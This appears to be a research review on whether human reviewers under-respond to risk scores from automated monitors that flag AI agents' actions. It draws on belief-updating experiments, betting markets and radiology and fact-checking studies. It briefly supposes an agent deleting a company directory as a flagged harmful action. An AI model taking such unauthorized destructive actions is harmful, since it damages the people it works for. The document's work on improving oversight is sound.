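# Do human reviewers pull AI risk scores toward the middle?

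## What compression of a risk score means

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending requests to other computers. Some companies that use them also run a monitor, a second automated system that watches for harmful or unauthorized actions, and a person decides whether each action it flags goes ahead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar setup for a model that works for hours or days at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

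A reviewer is a person who checks actions that a monitor has flagged. The monitor may also attach a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the action is harmful. One worry is that reviewers respond too weakly to scores near either end of the scale, so a very high score would leave them only fairly concerned and a very low one would reassure them less than it should.

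Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a directory on a company server, and the monitor scores the action 0.97. After reading the command and seeing the score, the reviewer puts the risk at perhaps 70%. The chance that the action is harmless has gone from about 1 in 33 to 3 in 10. This pattern is called compression, which means that final judgments vary less with the score than they should, so extreme scores end up nearer a middle value. The main difficulty is deciding how much judgments should vary, because the reviewer's 70% may be a mistake or exactly right.

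### Scores, frequencies and log odds

A monitor's scores are calibrated if they match how often actions turn out harmful, so that about 90% of the actions it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Calibration is a property of a large set of scores, so no single case can confirm or refute it. Calibrated scores can still be uninformative. If 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, a monitor that scores every action at 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful actions from harmless ones. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases in the set that are harmful, whatever their scores.

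Log odds are easier to combine than probabilities. The odds for a probability of 0.97 are 0.97/0.03, or about 32 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 3.48. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, 0.7 has 0.85, and 0.03 has −3.48. On this scale, the reviewer's move from 0.97 to 0.70 covers 2.6 units, more than the 2.2 units between 0.5 and 0.9.

Log odds help because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, becomes addition. Start with the log odds of the base rate. For each independent piece of evidence, add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable that evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. Real people need not add correctly. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested the claim that people ignore base rates when they revise their beliefs, using a more general model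 in which each term has its own weight. For a reviewer who has a score and also a reading of the case, the model becomes

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; b\,E_{\text{AI}} \;+\; c\,E_{\text{own}} \;+\; \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Here *p* is the reviewer's final probability of harm, *r* is the base rate, and the two *E* terms are the log likelihood ratios of the AI's evidence and the reviewer's own. The score weight *b* measures how strongly the AI's evidence moves the reviewer, and the own-evidence weight *c* does the same for their own reading. With *b* = *c* = 1 the equation is Bayes' rule for two independent, calibrated sources. (Grether's model weights the base rate too; this version holds that weight at 1.)

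A calibrated score already includes the base rate, so the AI's evidence is the score's log odds minus the base rate's log odds. With a base rate of 10%, whose log odds are −2.20, a score of 0.97 carries evidence of 3.48 + 2.20 = 5.67 (computed from unrounded values). A reviewer with no view of their own and *b* = 1 ends up at 97%, while one with *b* = 0.54 ends up at 70%. With a score of 0.01, the second reviewer ends up at about 3%. The "middle" toward which a low *b* pulls is therefore the base rate, here 10%, rather than 50%. The pull is toward even odds only when the base rate is itself 50%, or when the reviewer underweights the base rate as well.

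Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a similar equation for radiologists who receive AI predictions, but they include the base rate in the radiologist's own term. They define "automation neglect" as giving the AI less weight than one's own information. This is narrower than compression, because someone who halves both weights shows no automation neglect by this definition but still ends up too close to even odds.

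### Three routes to the same 70%

Perhaps 0.97 felt lower than 97%. A 10% chance can feel higher than 10% and a 90% chance lower than 90%, a distortion that researchers have documented for decades and often describe as a straight line in log odds. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, attribute it to noise in how the brain represents probabilities. On their account, people estimate a probability by combining a noisy internal signal with their expectations about which probabilities are common. The signal is most precise near 0 and 1, and the estimates are biased away from those regions. The pattern appeared when 86 people judged the share of dots of one color in an array, and again when people priced lotteries or chose between gambles. When the experimenters changed the dot proportions to cluster around two values, people's expectations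 shifted to match. If the same holds for risk scores, how extreme 0.97 feels depends partly on the scores a reviewer has seen before. But estimating dots is quite different from reading a printed number, and the lottery tasks are a closer comparison.

Researchers also disagree about where this distortion occurs. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of the experimental literature, treats probability weighting as an error in how people use their beliefs to make decisions, not in how they form or report them. On that view, a reviewer could believe the probability is 97% but act as though it were lower.

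Another reviewer understands the score but gives it too little weight relative to their own impression that the command was routine. In the equation, this is a *b* that is too low, and estimates of its size come from experiments that record both sources. One older explanation, which Benjamin reviews under the name conservatism bias, is that people find it hard to combine different sources of information. Slow learning about the monitor could have the same effect. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who watched an AI succeed and fail revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (a slope of 0.52). That slope is not an estimate of *b*, because it describes beliefs about the source rather than about a single case. But a reviewer who initially distrusted a good monitor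 and learned at that pace would underweight its scores for a long time.

A reviewer may also believe 97% but write down a lower number. People avoid the ends of a response scale. In a 1966 experiment that Benjamin cites, participants reported less extreme beliefs when they answered in probabilities, which stop at 0 and 1, than when they answered in odds or log odds. Such a reviewer may still block the deletion, since only the recorded number is compressed. Benjamin distinguishes this from extreme-belief aversion, a reluctance to hold or express near-certainty on any scale. The distinction matters for oversight because a real change in belief can move a reviewer across the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which they should act. A change in the recorded number alone has no effect unless someone else relies on that number.

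A plot of judgments against scores shows the same shallow line for each of these reviewers, but changes to the task can distinguish them. If the gap between judgments and scores closes when reviewers see the score without the case, their own reading of the case was probably displacing the score. If it closes when they answer in odds, the response scale caused it. A gap that remains after both changes suggests that the cause is how reviewers read the number itself, or a general distrust of the monitor.

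### When 70% is the right answer

In some problems the gap is clearly an error. Benjamin retells an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and a second holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a dozen chips, eight red and four blue. The probability that they came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but Edwards reported that most people's intuitive answer is 70% or 80%. These are the same numbers as in the example of the reviewer and the deletion, but here the lower figure can't be justified. The base rate is one half, the contents of the urns are known, and nobody has private information about the chips, whereas none of this is guaranteed for a flagged action.

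First, the score may be overconfident. If only 70% of the actions that a monitor scores near 0.97 turn out to be harmful, a reviewer who says 70% is right. Research on guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the models' expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 13.8 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, a widely known guard, and 8.8 for their own model. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard that reasons before giving its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so a score of 1 from that model means little more than "yes". A simpler guard that only produced a label had a calibration error of 4.3 percentage points,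 which a single adjustment reduced to 1.5. All of these models moderate text and do not supervise agents, so the figures are no guide to any particular monitor, but they do show that a classifier's accuracy is not enough reason to take its extreme scores at face value.

AI scores can also be too cautious, in which case a reviewer should push them outward. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time but whose original probabilities were too cautious for that accuracy, because its makers had trained it on human probability judgments. The reviewer's own impressions, the other source in the equation, can be miscalibrated too. The experiment's 300 participants were novices judging whether images showed a type of immature white blood cell that can indicate cancer, and their initial judgments were far too extreme. Based on the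 average calibration curves, when a novice said 97%, the cell was of that type only about three-quarters of the time. A reviewer whose impressions are this overstated should shrink them before combining them with any score, and *c* = 1 would then be too high.

Lek and colleagues convert their model's score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, as they were in the model's training sample. Harmful actions presumably make up much less than half of what an agent does in deployment. Under the equal-shares assumption, a score of 0.97 means the evidence favors harm by about 32 to 1. If 7% of the actions in deployment are harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 71%, and if 1% are harmful, it gives about 25%. The right base rate is the share of harmful actions among all the actions the monitor scores. Flagged actions are harmful more often, but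 they are flagged because of their scores, so a reviewer who starts from that higher rate and then adds the full evidence counts it twice.

Correcting for a lower base rate lowers every probability, so it moves 0.97 toward the middle and 0.03 further from it. A reviewer who moves both high and low scores toward the middle therefore cannot be correcting for the base rate alone. Overconfidence in the monitor would justify moving both.

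The reviewer also has information that the monitor lacks. The user whose session has stopped may remember asking for that directory to be deleted. If such a request is fourteen times as probable when the deletion is harmless as when it is harmful, remembering it lowers the probability of harm from 97% to 70%, with *b* and *c* both at 1. Agarwal and colleagues give a medical example. Their AI used only the chest X-ray, where a cloudy patch could be fluid, pus or blood. The radiologist can also read the patient's history. A persistent cough makes pneumonia the likely cause, and without one, cancer becomes more likely.

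If the monitor and the reviewer both react to the same alarming command, their alarms are partly the same evidence, and adding them at full weight overstates the risk. A weight below 1 on the score can therefore be correct even when the monitor is perfectly calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues call the failure to allow for this overlap "signal dependence neglect", and it can make a reviewer's judgment too extreme.

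### What a test has to measure

A gap between the score and the reviewer's judgment therefore does not by itself show bias. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame poor decisions on bias only if they gave participants the information a perfectly rational person would need to find the best response. Researchers then compare each decision with that best response rather than with the outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a reliable forecast of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues found that, of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's judgment, only 10 met this requirement in at least one condition.

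A test for compression has to record the score, the reviewer's judgment without it, the judgment with it, and the truth. Researchers need the unaided judgment to tell a low *b* from a reviewer who had good reasons to disagree, and they need the truth to tell whether the reviewer should have believed the score. Agarwal and colleagues describe the ideal data as the same person judging the same case with and without the AI, and one of their designs comes close. Radiologists assessed each of 60 patients under four conditions, with and without AI predictions and with and without the clinical history. Repeat readings of the same patient were at least two weeks apart so that memory would fade. For the truth, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists, since many of the medical conditions have no definitive test and doctors follow up only the patients they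 already suspect of having them. Agent oversight has a similar problem, because once a reviewer blocks an action, nobody sees what it would have done unless the researchers staged it.

With such data, the correct answer for each case is an estimate of how often harm occurs given both the score and the reviewer's unaided view, and we can check whether the aided judgment falls short of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from relying on an AI too much or too little overall and one from failing to tell which cases the AI judges better. Averages can therefore mislead, because a reviewer could rely on the monitor the right amount on average and still overrule it on the wrong actions.

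## How people respond to strong and weak evidence in laboratory tests

The correct answer for a real flagged action is often unknown, so researchers who study belief revision use games of chance like Edwards's urns. In the simplest version, the experimenter draws a single chip from one of two equally likely bags. Suppose one bag holds 75 red chips and 25 blue, and the other holds the reverse. A red chip is three times as likely to be drawn from the mostly red bag as from the other, so drawing one raises the log odds of the mostly red bag from 0 to ln 3, or 1.10, which is a probability of 75%. If the experimenter puts the chip back and draws red again from the same bag, the log odds rise by another 1.10 and the probability becomes 90%. A blue chip on the second draw would return the probability to 50%.

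Edwards and Lawrence Phillips published experiments of this kind in 1966. People usually revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, and they fell further short when each chip carried more information. Psychologists called this pattern conservatism. Benjamin calls it underinference and treats conservatism bias as one possible cause. His review strongly supports the original finding, and he found more agreement than he expected that people infer too little from evidence even when the samples are small. People also give too little weight to the base rate.

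However, none of the experiments behind that conclusion tested how people respond to one draw of very weak evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Benjamin's survey covers 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers on problems like the one with the chips. In every paper where participants saw a single draw, the bags were at least as lopsided as 60 to 40.

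### A default strength for evidence

Augenblick and colleagues start from the idea that people often know which way a piece of evidence points but not how far it should move them. For example, people may know that a good poll raises a candidate's chances but not by how much. Someone with only a rough estimate of the evidence's strength does well to pull that estimate toward the strength such evidence usually has. They will then overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

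Call the true strength of the evidence *S*, the size of its log likelihood ratio without the sign. For the red chip, *S* is 1.10. The person's estimate of *S* contains random error. If both the true strengths and the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the best guess is a weighted average of the log of the estimate and the log of the typical strength. Averaged over many estimates, this gives

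$$\text{perceived strength} = k\,S^{\beta}$$

where β lies between 0 and 1. It equals the variance of the true (log) strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. With perfect estimates β is 1, and people respond correctly. With useless estimates β is 0, and they respond equally to everything. The constant *k* depends on the default, and over-inference turns into under-inference where *S* equals *k* to the power 1/(1 − β).

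The first test, in 2021, replaced chips with cards. Five hundred people recruited online each completed 12 rounds, in which they saw one card from a green or a purple deck and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The decks had either 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the probabilities hard to calculate mentally. The evidence ranged from almost uninformative (*S* = 0.02) to strong (*S* = 3.00, a deck in which about 95% of the cards were one suit). Nearly everyone moved their estimates in the right direction. On average, they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. The fitted values were *k* = 0.88 and β = 0.76.

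A second experiment in 2024, again with 500 people, also varied the base rate, giving the green deck a probability of one half, one third or one quarter before the draw. It gave *k* = 0.89 and β = 0.61. Participants somewhat underweighted the base rate, but correcting for this hardly changed the result. They switched from over-inference to under-inference when 64% of a deck was one suit in the 2021 experiment and 68% in the 2024 experiment.

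The fitted formulas imply these answers when the two decks are equally likely:

| Correct answer | Strength *S* | Answer implied by 2021 fit | Answer implied by 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 52% | 53% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 56% | 58% |
| 64% | 0.58 | 64% | 65% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 72% | 72% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 88% | 85% |

Errors on weak evidence are small in percentage points. If someone treats a nearly worthless card as twice as informative as it is, they answer 52% instead of 51%, while the error on the strongest cards in the table is seven to ten points.

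For a reviewer, the formula means that the score weight *b* is above 1 for scores near the base rate and falls as the score moves away from it. Take the earlier example, with a base rate of 10% and a score of 0.97. The evidence has a strength of 5.67, and the formula gives a judgment of 75% with the 2021 values or 59% with the 2024 values. A score of 0.01 is much closer to the base rate in log odds, so its evidence has a strength of only 2.40, and the formula gives a judgment of about 2%. So when harm is rare, high scores should be compressed more than low ones. This is an extrapolation, though, since 5.67 is nearly twice the strength of the strongest card that anyone saw.

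A more basic difference is that the card players had to work out how strong the evidence was, whereas a reviewer with a calibrated score and no other information already has the correct probability. The theory applies only if the reviewer treats the score as a vague warning and has to judge its strength, or has to combine it with other information, as people do in the experiments with AI predictions.

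The theory also requires people to know which way the evidence points, and people reading risk scores may not. If 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, a score of 0.20 is evidence for harm, with a likelihood ratio of about 12 to 1. A reviewer who does not know the base rate may see a number well below one half and feel reassured. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure of the direction to respond less to the evidence, which generally produces under-inference.

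### Basketball, betting and options

Card-deck problems resemble a mathematics exam, so the same researchers tried a task that people understand from experience. They asked 500 basketball fans for the probability that a team would win, before and after a made or missed shot. Each fan judged 16 events, four in each quarter of a game. A basket late in a game is stronger evidence about the result than an early one, and the researchers took the correct probabilities from a calculator based on past games. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it. They went from overweighting events to underweighting them around the third quarter.

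The fitted values here were *k* = 0.40 and β = 0.41, which puts the switch from over- to under-inference at a strength of about 0.21, equivalent to a deck with only 55% of one suit. The switching point is therefore not universal. The default probably comes from the evidence people are used to in a given setting. In the 2021 card experiment, half of the strengths were at or below 0.50 and half were at or above 0.75, and the switch came at 0.58. A reviewer who mostly sees strong evidence might therefore have a higher default and under-respond less to a score of 0.97.

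Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern in markets where people had real money at stake. They used more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other. They also used more than 4 million prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index, covering 955 expiration dates between 1996 and 2018. The price of a bet implies a probability, but nobody knows what the correct probability was at each moment, so the researchers needed a test that works without it.

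The test measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p* over time. If someone updates correctly, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. More movement than that suggests overreaction, and less suggests underreaction. Suppose a team's chance of winning is 50% and news will move it to 60% or 40%, with equal probability. Movement is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.24, which is also 0.01. A probability that rises by three points and falls back again has movement of 0.0018 and no reduction in uncertainty.

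In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little at some point later. In basketball, the switch came near the end of the third quarter, as it did among the fans in the experiment. Option prices moved too much until about 10 trading days before expiration. If people updated correctly, the slope would be 1 when average movement is regressed on average uncertainty reduction. The slopes were between 0.81 and 0.95 for the sports and 0.68 for the options, or 0.73 after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk.

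The markets are weaker evidence about individuals than the experiments are, because prices reflect whoever is trading. Time to the end of a game is also only a proxy for the strength of the news. Base-rate neglect can produce excess movement too, as Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the market results make it hard to dismiss the pattern as the result of low stakes or unfamiliar arithmetic.

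### Doubt about one's own answer

Two people can see the same evidence and change their estimates by very different amounts. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, attributed part of the difference to how sure people are of their own answers. Their experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, used standard problems about lotteries, belief revision and economic forecasts. After a belief problem, they asked how certain the participant was that the correct probability lay within one percentage point of their answer. They call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. Participants had some doubt about more than 90% of their answers in the belief tasks.

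The more doubt people had, the closer their beliefs were to 50:50. This relationship held from the most confident quarter of answers to the least confident. Enke and Graeber also deliberately made some problems harder, for instance by writing a base rate as an algebraic expression or adding another random stage. This increased people's doubt and moved their beliefs closer to 50:50. Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which people combine the result of a noisy mental calculation with a default answer, giving the default more weight when the calculation is noisier.

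The effect of compression depends on the default. Suppose a reviewer moves a fifth of the way from the right answer to 50%. A correct 97% becomes 88%, and a correct 3% becomes 12%, which quadruples the estimated risk. If harm is rare, the correct probability is low for most actions, so this compression would mainly make reviewers too worried about harmless actions. In the theory of Augenblick and colleagues, the reviewer instead knows the base rate and errs only about how far to move from it.

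The two accounts also differ on weak evidence. When the correct answer is 55%, a pull toward 50:50 should produce answers below 55%, but the card players went above it. Enke and Graeber did not test evidence that weak. When Augenblick and colleagues added the same kind of question about certainty to their 2024 experiment, people with more doubt seemed to overreact more to weak cards and underreact more to strong ones, although the estimate was imprecise. Doubt may therefore indicate how strongly people fall back on a default, but not what that default is. Enke and Graeber's account does explain why the same person compresses more in one problem than in another, which the card formula does not, and it gives researchers a simple way to predict this.

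Neither account was designed for tasks in which people have no evidence to combine, such as judging the share of dots of one color. The straight line in log odds does cover such tasks, and Zhang and Maloney report in *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) that experimenters can change both its slope and its height. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, a paper on how people rate their confidence, gives the equation:

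$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \;=\; \gamma \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;+\; (1-\gamma)\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here *p* is the true probability, π is the probability as the person perceives or reports it, and *p*₀ is the one probability that is not distorted. With γ = 0.7 and *p*₀ = 0.5, a true probability of 97% is perceived or reported as 92%, and 3% as 8%. A γ above 1 would instead push answers toward 0% or 100%. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* reports both patterns. Most of the 22 participants overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite.

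The straight line is useful because it covers so many tasks, including ones close to reading a number off a screen. But it only describes the pattern, and explaining it takes a further theory, such as the noise in the brain that Tong and colleagues propose. The line also cannot reproduce the results with weak cards. If γ is 0.7 and *p*₀ is 0.5, a correct 55% becomes 54%, whereas the card players went too far toward whichever color the card favored. Moving *p*₀ would not fix this, because it would raise or lower all the answers together.

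When the base rate is 50%, a reviewer who misperceives the final probability (γ = 0.7) gives the same answers as one who underweights the evidence (a constant score weight of *b* = 0.7). A test can distinguish them only by changing the base rate.

### Several features at once

In the card task, one number determines how strong the evidence is, but a flagged action has several relevant features, such as the score, the monitor's record and what the agent has done before. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) shows that people who are insensitive to a single feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the card experiments. It also shows that people who are insensitive to more than one feature can become too sensitive to another and overreact to both weak and strong signals.

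Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, an earlier version of the work, give an example that is easy to follow in numbers. Participants learn a firm's monthly profits and judge whether it is a good firm or a bad one. Profits have some persistence ρ, meaning that part of one month's result carries over to the next, and each month brings a random shock of size ε. When persistence is high, this month's profit mostly reflects last month's and tells us little about the firm. In the simplest case the strength of the evidence is

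$$S = (1-\rho)\,\varepsilon + \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{2}$$

Someone who ignores the actual persistence and assumes a typical value of 0.6 can overreact or underreact, depending on the true value. If the true persistence is 0.9, a small shock of 0.2 has a strength of 0.025 and a large shock of 2 has a strength of 0.205, but the person treats them as 0.16 and 0.88. Both are far too high, and the gap is wider for the large shock. If the true persistence is 0.1, the correct strengths are 0.585 and 2.205, so the person underreacts to both.

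The participants behaved much like this. Bastianello and Imas estimate that, when judging the type of firm, people ignored persistence and gave the size of the shock about half the correct attention. Extra questions that drew attention to persistence made people respond more to it but less to the size of the shock, which suggests that attention is limited.

People reviewing flagged actions might similarly neglect the monitor's accuracy. A reviewer who notices the score but assumes every monitor is about average would over-respond to extreme scores from a poor monitor and under-respond to the same scores from an excellent one. These experiments didn't test risk scores, so this is an analogy, but it gives a reason not to expect reviewers to pull scores toward the middle in every case.

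Whether people underreact or overreact to evidence also depends on the question they are answering. Bastianello and Imas note that underreaction dominates when people infer a hidden state, such as whether a firm is good, while overreaction dominates when they forecast a future value, such as the firm's profits. Participants thought of coin flips when inferring a state and of companies when forecasting a value. Similarly, asking a reviewer whether an agent is misbehaving could produce a different bias from asking what it will do next.

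### Whether random error is enough

All of this assumes that the compression is in people's beliefs. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, suggested that much of it could come from random error combined with how researchers arrange the data. They were trying to explain why studies of belief revision found people too cautious, while studies of calibration, which group cases by the answer people gave, usually found them too confident.

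In a hypothetical example, a reviewer judges 300 cases. The correct probability is 10% for 100 cases, 50% for another 100 and 90% for the rest. The reviewer has no bias and always reaches the correct probability privately, but sometimes reports a neighboring value by mistake. The table shows the number of reports.

| Correct probability | Reports of 10% | Reports of 50% | Reports of 90% | Average report |
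|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 18% |
| 50% | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 20 | 80 | 82% |
| **Average correct probability** | 18% | 50% | 82% | |

In the bottom row, where the correct probability is 90%, the average report is 82%, which looks like compression. In the column of 90% reports, the correct probability averages 82%, so the same reviewer looks overconfident. The same set of slips produces both patterns. Slips at the ends of the scale can only go toward the middle, which lowers the average report in the bottom row, and the 90% column also includes slips from less certain cases.

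Whether reviewers appear to compress risk scores can depend on how their decisions are grouped. A company that groups decisions by the monitor's score may conclude that its reviewers need to be bolder, while one that groups them by the reviewers' own estimates may conclude that they need to be more careful. Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence in this way have changed the meaning of the word and are no longer discussing what psychologists set out to explain. Even if they have, a reviewer whose reports contain errors still gives estimates of 90% when 82% would be accurate.

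Some designs can still distinguish errors from a systematic pull. Medians help because the median report for the 90% cases in the table is 90%, and repeated judgments of the same case show how large the errors are. The response to weak cards is the strongest evidence against errors as the only explanation. If the correct answer is 55%, errors have plenty of room on both sides and should roughly cancel, and random guesses across the whole scale would pull the average toward 50%. Neither would produce the 56% to 58% that the fitted formulas give.

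The market data are more vulnerable to noise. Random noise in prices adds movement without reducing uncertainty, so it could account for some of the apparent overreaction early in a game. It cannot explain why prices move too little near the end, because noise only adds movement. For the options data, Augenblick and colleagues also corrected for noise and found very similar patterns.

The objection still applies to Enke and Graeber's experiments, because a harder problem could simply cause more slips. But noise is part of their explanation. They take no position on whether the noise itself pulls answers toward the middle or whether people deliberately stay near the middle because they know their reasoning is unreliable. The distinction matters in practice because averaging several judgments reduces slips but not a caution that everyone shares.

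Averages over people can also mislead, because a person who ignores some evidence and uses the rest correctly can have the same average response as one who slightly underweights everything. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found that participants acted as if they had missed 28% of the signals they received and misread 19% of those that contradicted their existing beliefs. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, separated a range of biases by asking people for full belief distributions instead of single numbers. He found large differences between individuals, and most of the biases averaged out across the group.

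In the equation with score weight *b* and own-evidence weight *c*, random error causes bias mainly through the measure of the reviewer's own evidence. Researchers know the score exactly, so errors in the final judgment do not bias the estimate of *b* as long as they average out in log odds and do not cluster at the ends of the scale. But researchers have to infer the reviewer's own evidence from an unaided judgment, which contains its own errors. These errors make the estimated *c* too low. If the reviewer and the monitor tend to agree, these errors also make the estimated *b* too high, because the estimate then includes some of the effect of what the reviewer had already noticed. A study can therefore find that reviewers give the score its full weight when they actually give it less.

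## How reviewers weigh the AI's score against their own view

Two experiments, by overlapping groups of economists, estimated how much weight people gave to an AI's evidence and to their own. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays, and in the other, members of the public checked facts. Both groups responded too weakly to the AI. The estimates suggest that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, while the fact-checkers gave their own evidence too much.

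### Radiologists and an AI that reads X-rays

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues involved 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each of several conditions. Before they started, the radiologists studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and had to answer questions correctly, including one about what a prediction of 80% means.

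The main results concern two broad conditions, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked.

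When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the experts' verdicts. Seeing the patient's clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. They became more accurate when the prediction was near 0, meaning that a condition was probably absent, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale. Seeing the AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but it hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not do worse on average after seeing an extra prediction, because they could ignore it. The harm from middling predictions is therefore a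 sign that the radiologists combined the evidence incorrectly.

The researchers estimated the weights using the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. They measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the experts found the condition for each prediction, rather than by the score shown on screen. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to limit the distortion from errors in the unaided estimates. The score weight *b* was 0.26 and the own-evidence weight *c* was 0.88.

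Some simple explanations for the low *b* don't fit. Open distrust is unlikely, because only 16% of the radiologists said in a final survey that the AI was inaccurate. Lack of pay for extra effort doesn't explain it either, because offering a random group a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists also lowered their estimates, on average, when the AI's prediction was near 0, which they wouldn't have done if fear of being sued for ruling out a disease had made them revise only upward.

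### Counting the same evidence twice

Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why middling predictions did harm. Suppose a radiologist weighs their own evidence correctly and knows what the AI adds to it, but adjusts their estimate too little. The estimate still moves in the right direction. If it crosses the decision threshold, the correct estimate lies further along on the same side, so the new decision is right. Seeing the AI's prediction can therefore correct a wrong decision but cannot make a right one wrong. For the prediction to make the decision worse, the radiologist must adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

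Both can happen when people treat overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose 15% of patients have a cloudy patch, which is about how common the two conditions were in the experiment. A radiologist reads an X-ray and estimates the chance of a patch at 40%. A calibrated AI, whose score already reflects everything the radiologist saw, gives 30%. The correct answer is 30%, because the radiologist's impression adds no information to the score.

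But 0.30 is twice the base rate, so on its own it is evidence for the condition. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence and gives it full weight moves from 40% up to 62%. With the estimated weights, the answer is 47%, which is still a move in the wrong direction. (This uses the researchers' own version of the equation, in which *c* applies to the base rate too.)

The radiologists' reports show the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 0.2 and 0.6, their average estimates rose, although correctly combining the evidence would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also compared how each prediction should shift an estimate on its own with how it should shift one that already reflects the radiologist's reading. In 22.5% of readings, the two shifts were in opposite directions, and the AI made estimates worse by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the shifts were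 in the same direction, and a radiologist who ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own would, if anything, have adjusted too little. The AI improved these estimates by 0.095. In the remaining readings, where ignoring the overlap could lead a radiologist to adjust too much, the AI made estimates worse by 0.032.

A model in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted the data much better than two models in which they allow for it. The weight on the AI's score, *b*, was also low in those two models, at 0.25 and 0.53. It depends less on the choice of model than on how researchers measure the radiologists' own evidence. The main estimate uses the unaided reports without adjustment. When the researchers first recalibrated these reports to match how often the experts found the condition, the best-fitting model had weights of 0.60 and 0.64. Both are still too low for independent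 sources, but they are nearly equal. So the finding that radiologists under-responded to the AI is better supported than the finding that they favored their own reading over it.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about extreme scores. Before converting probabilities to log odds, the researchers raised every value below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowered every value above 0.95 to 0.95, so they treated a radiologist's report of 96% the same as one of 99.9%. Few patients had AI predictions above 0.8, so the evidence on confident predictions comes almost entirely from patients who probably didn't have the condition. In agent oversight, those predictions correspond to scores that indicate low risk.

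The AI's advantage is also less certain. When the researchers replaced the five experts' verdicts with the pooled judgments of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI ranked only at the 43rd to 48th percentile. That standard probably favors the radiologists, who may share mistakes with their colleagues, but the result shows that the comparison depends heavily on whose judgments are treated as correct.

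### Members of the public checking facts

The truth is easier to establish for facts that people can look up. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024 to check 30 statements each. The statements came from a database that annotators had built from Wikipedia, and 65% of the statements in the database were true. For each statement, participants saw an AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then used a slider to give their own probability. They could use any outside source, and said they did so for 64% of the statements.

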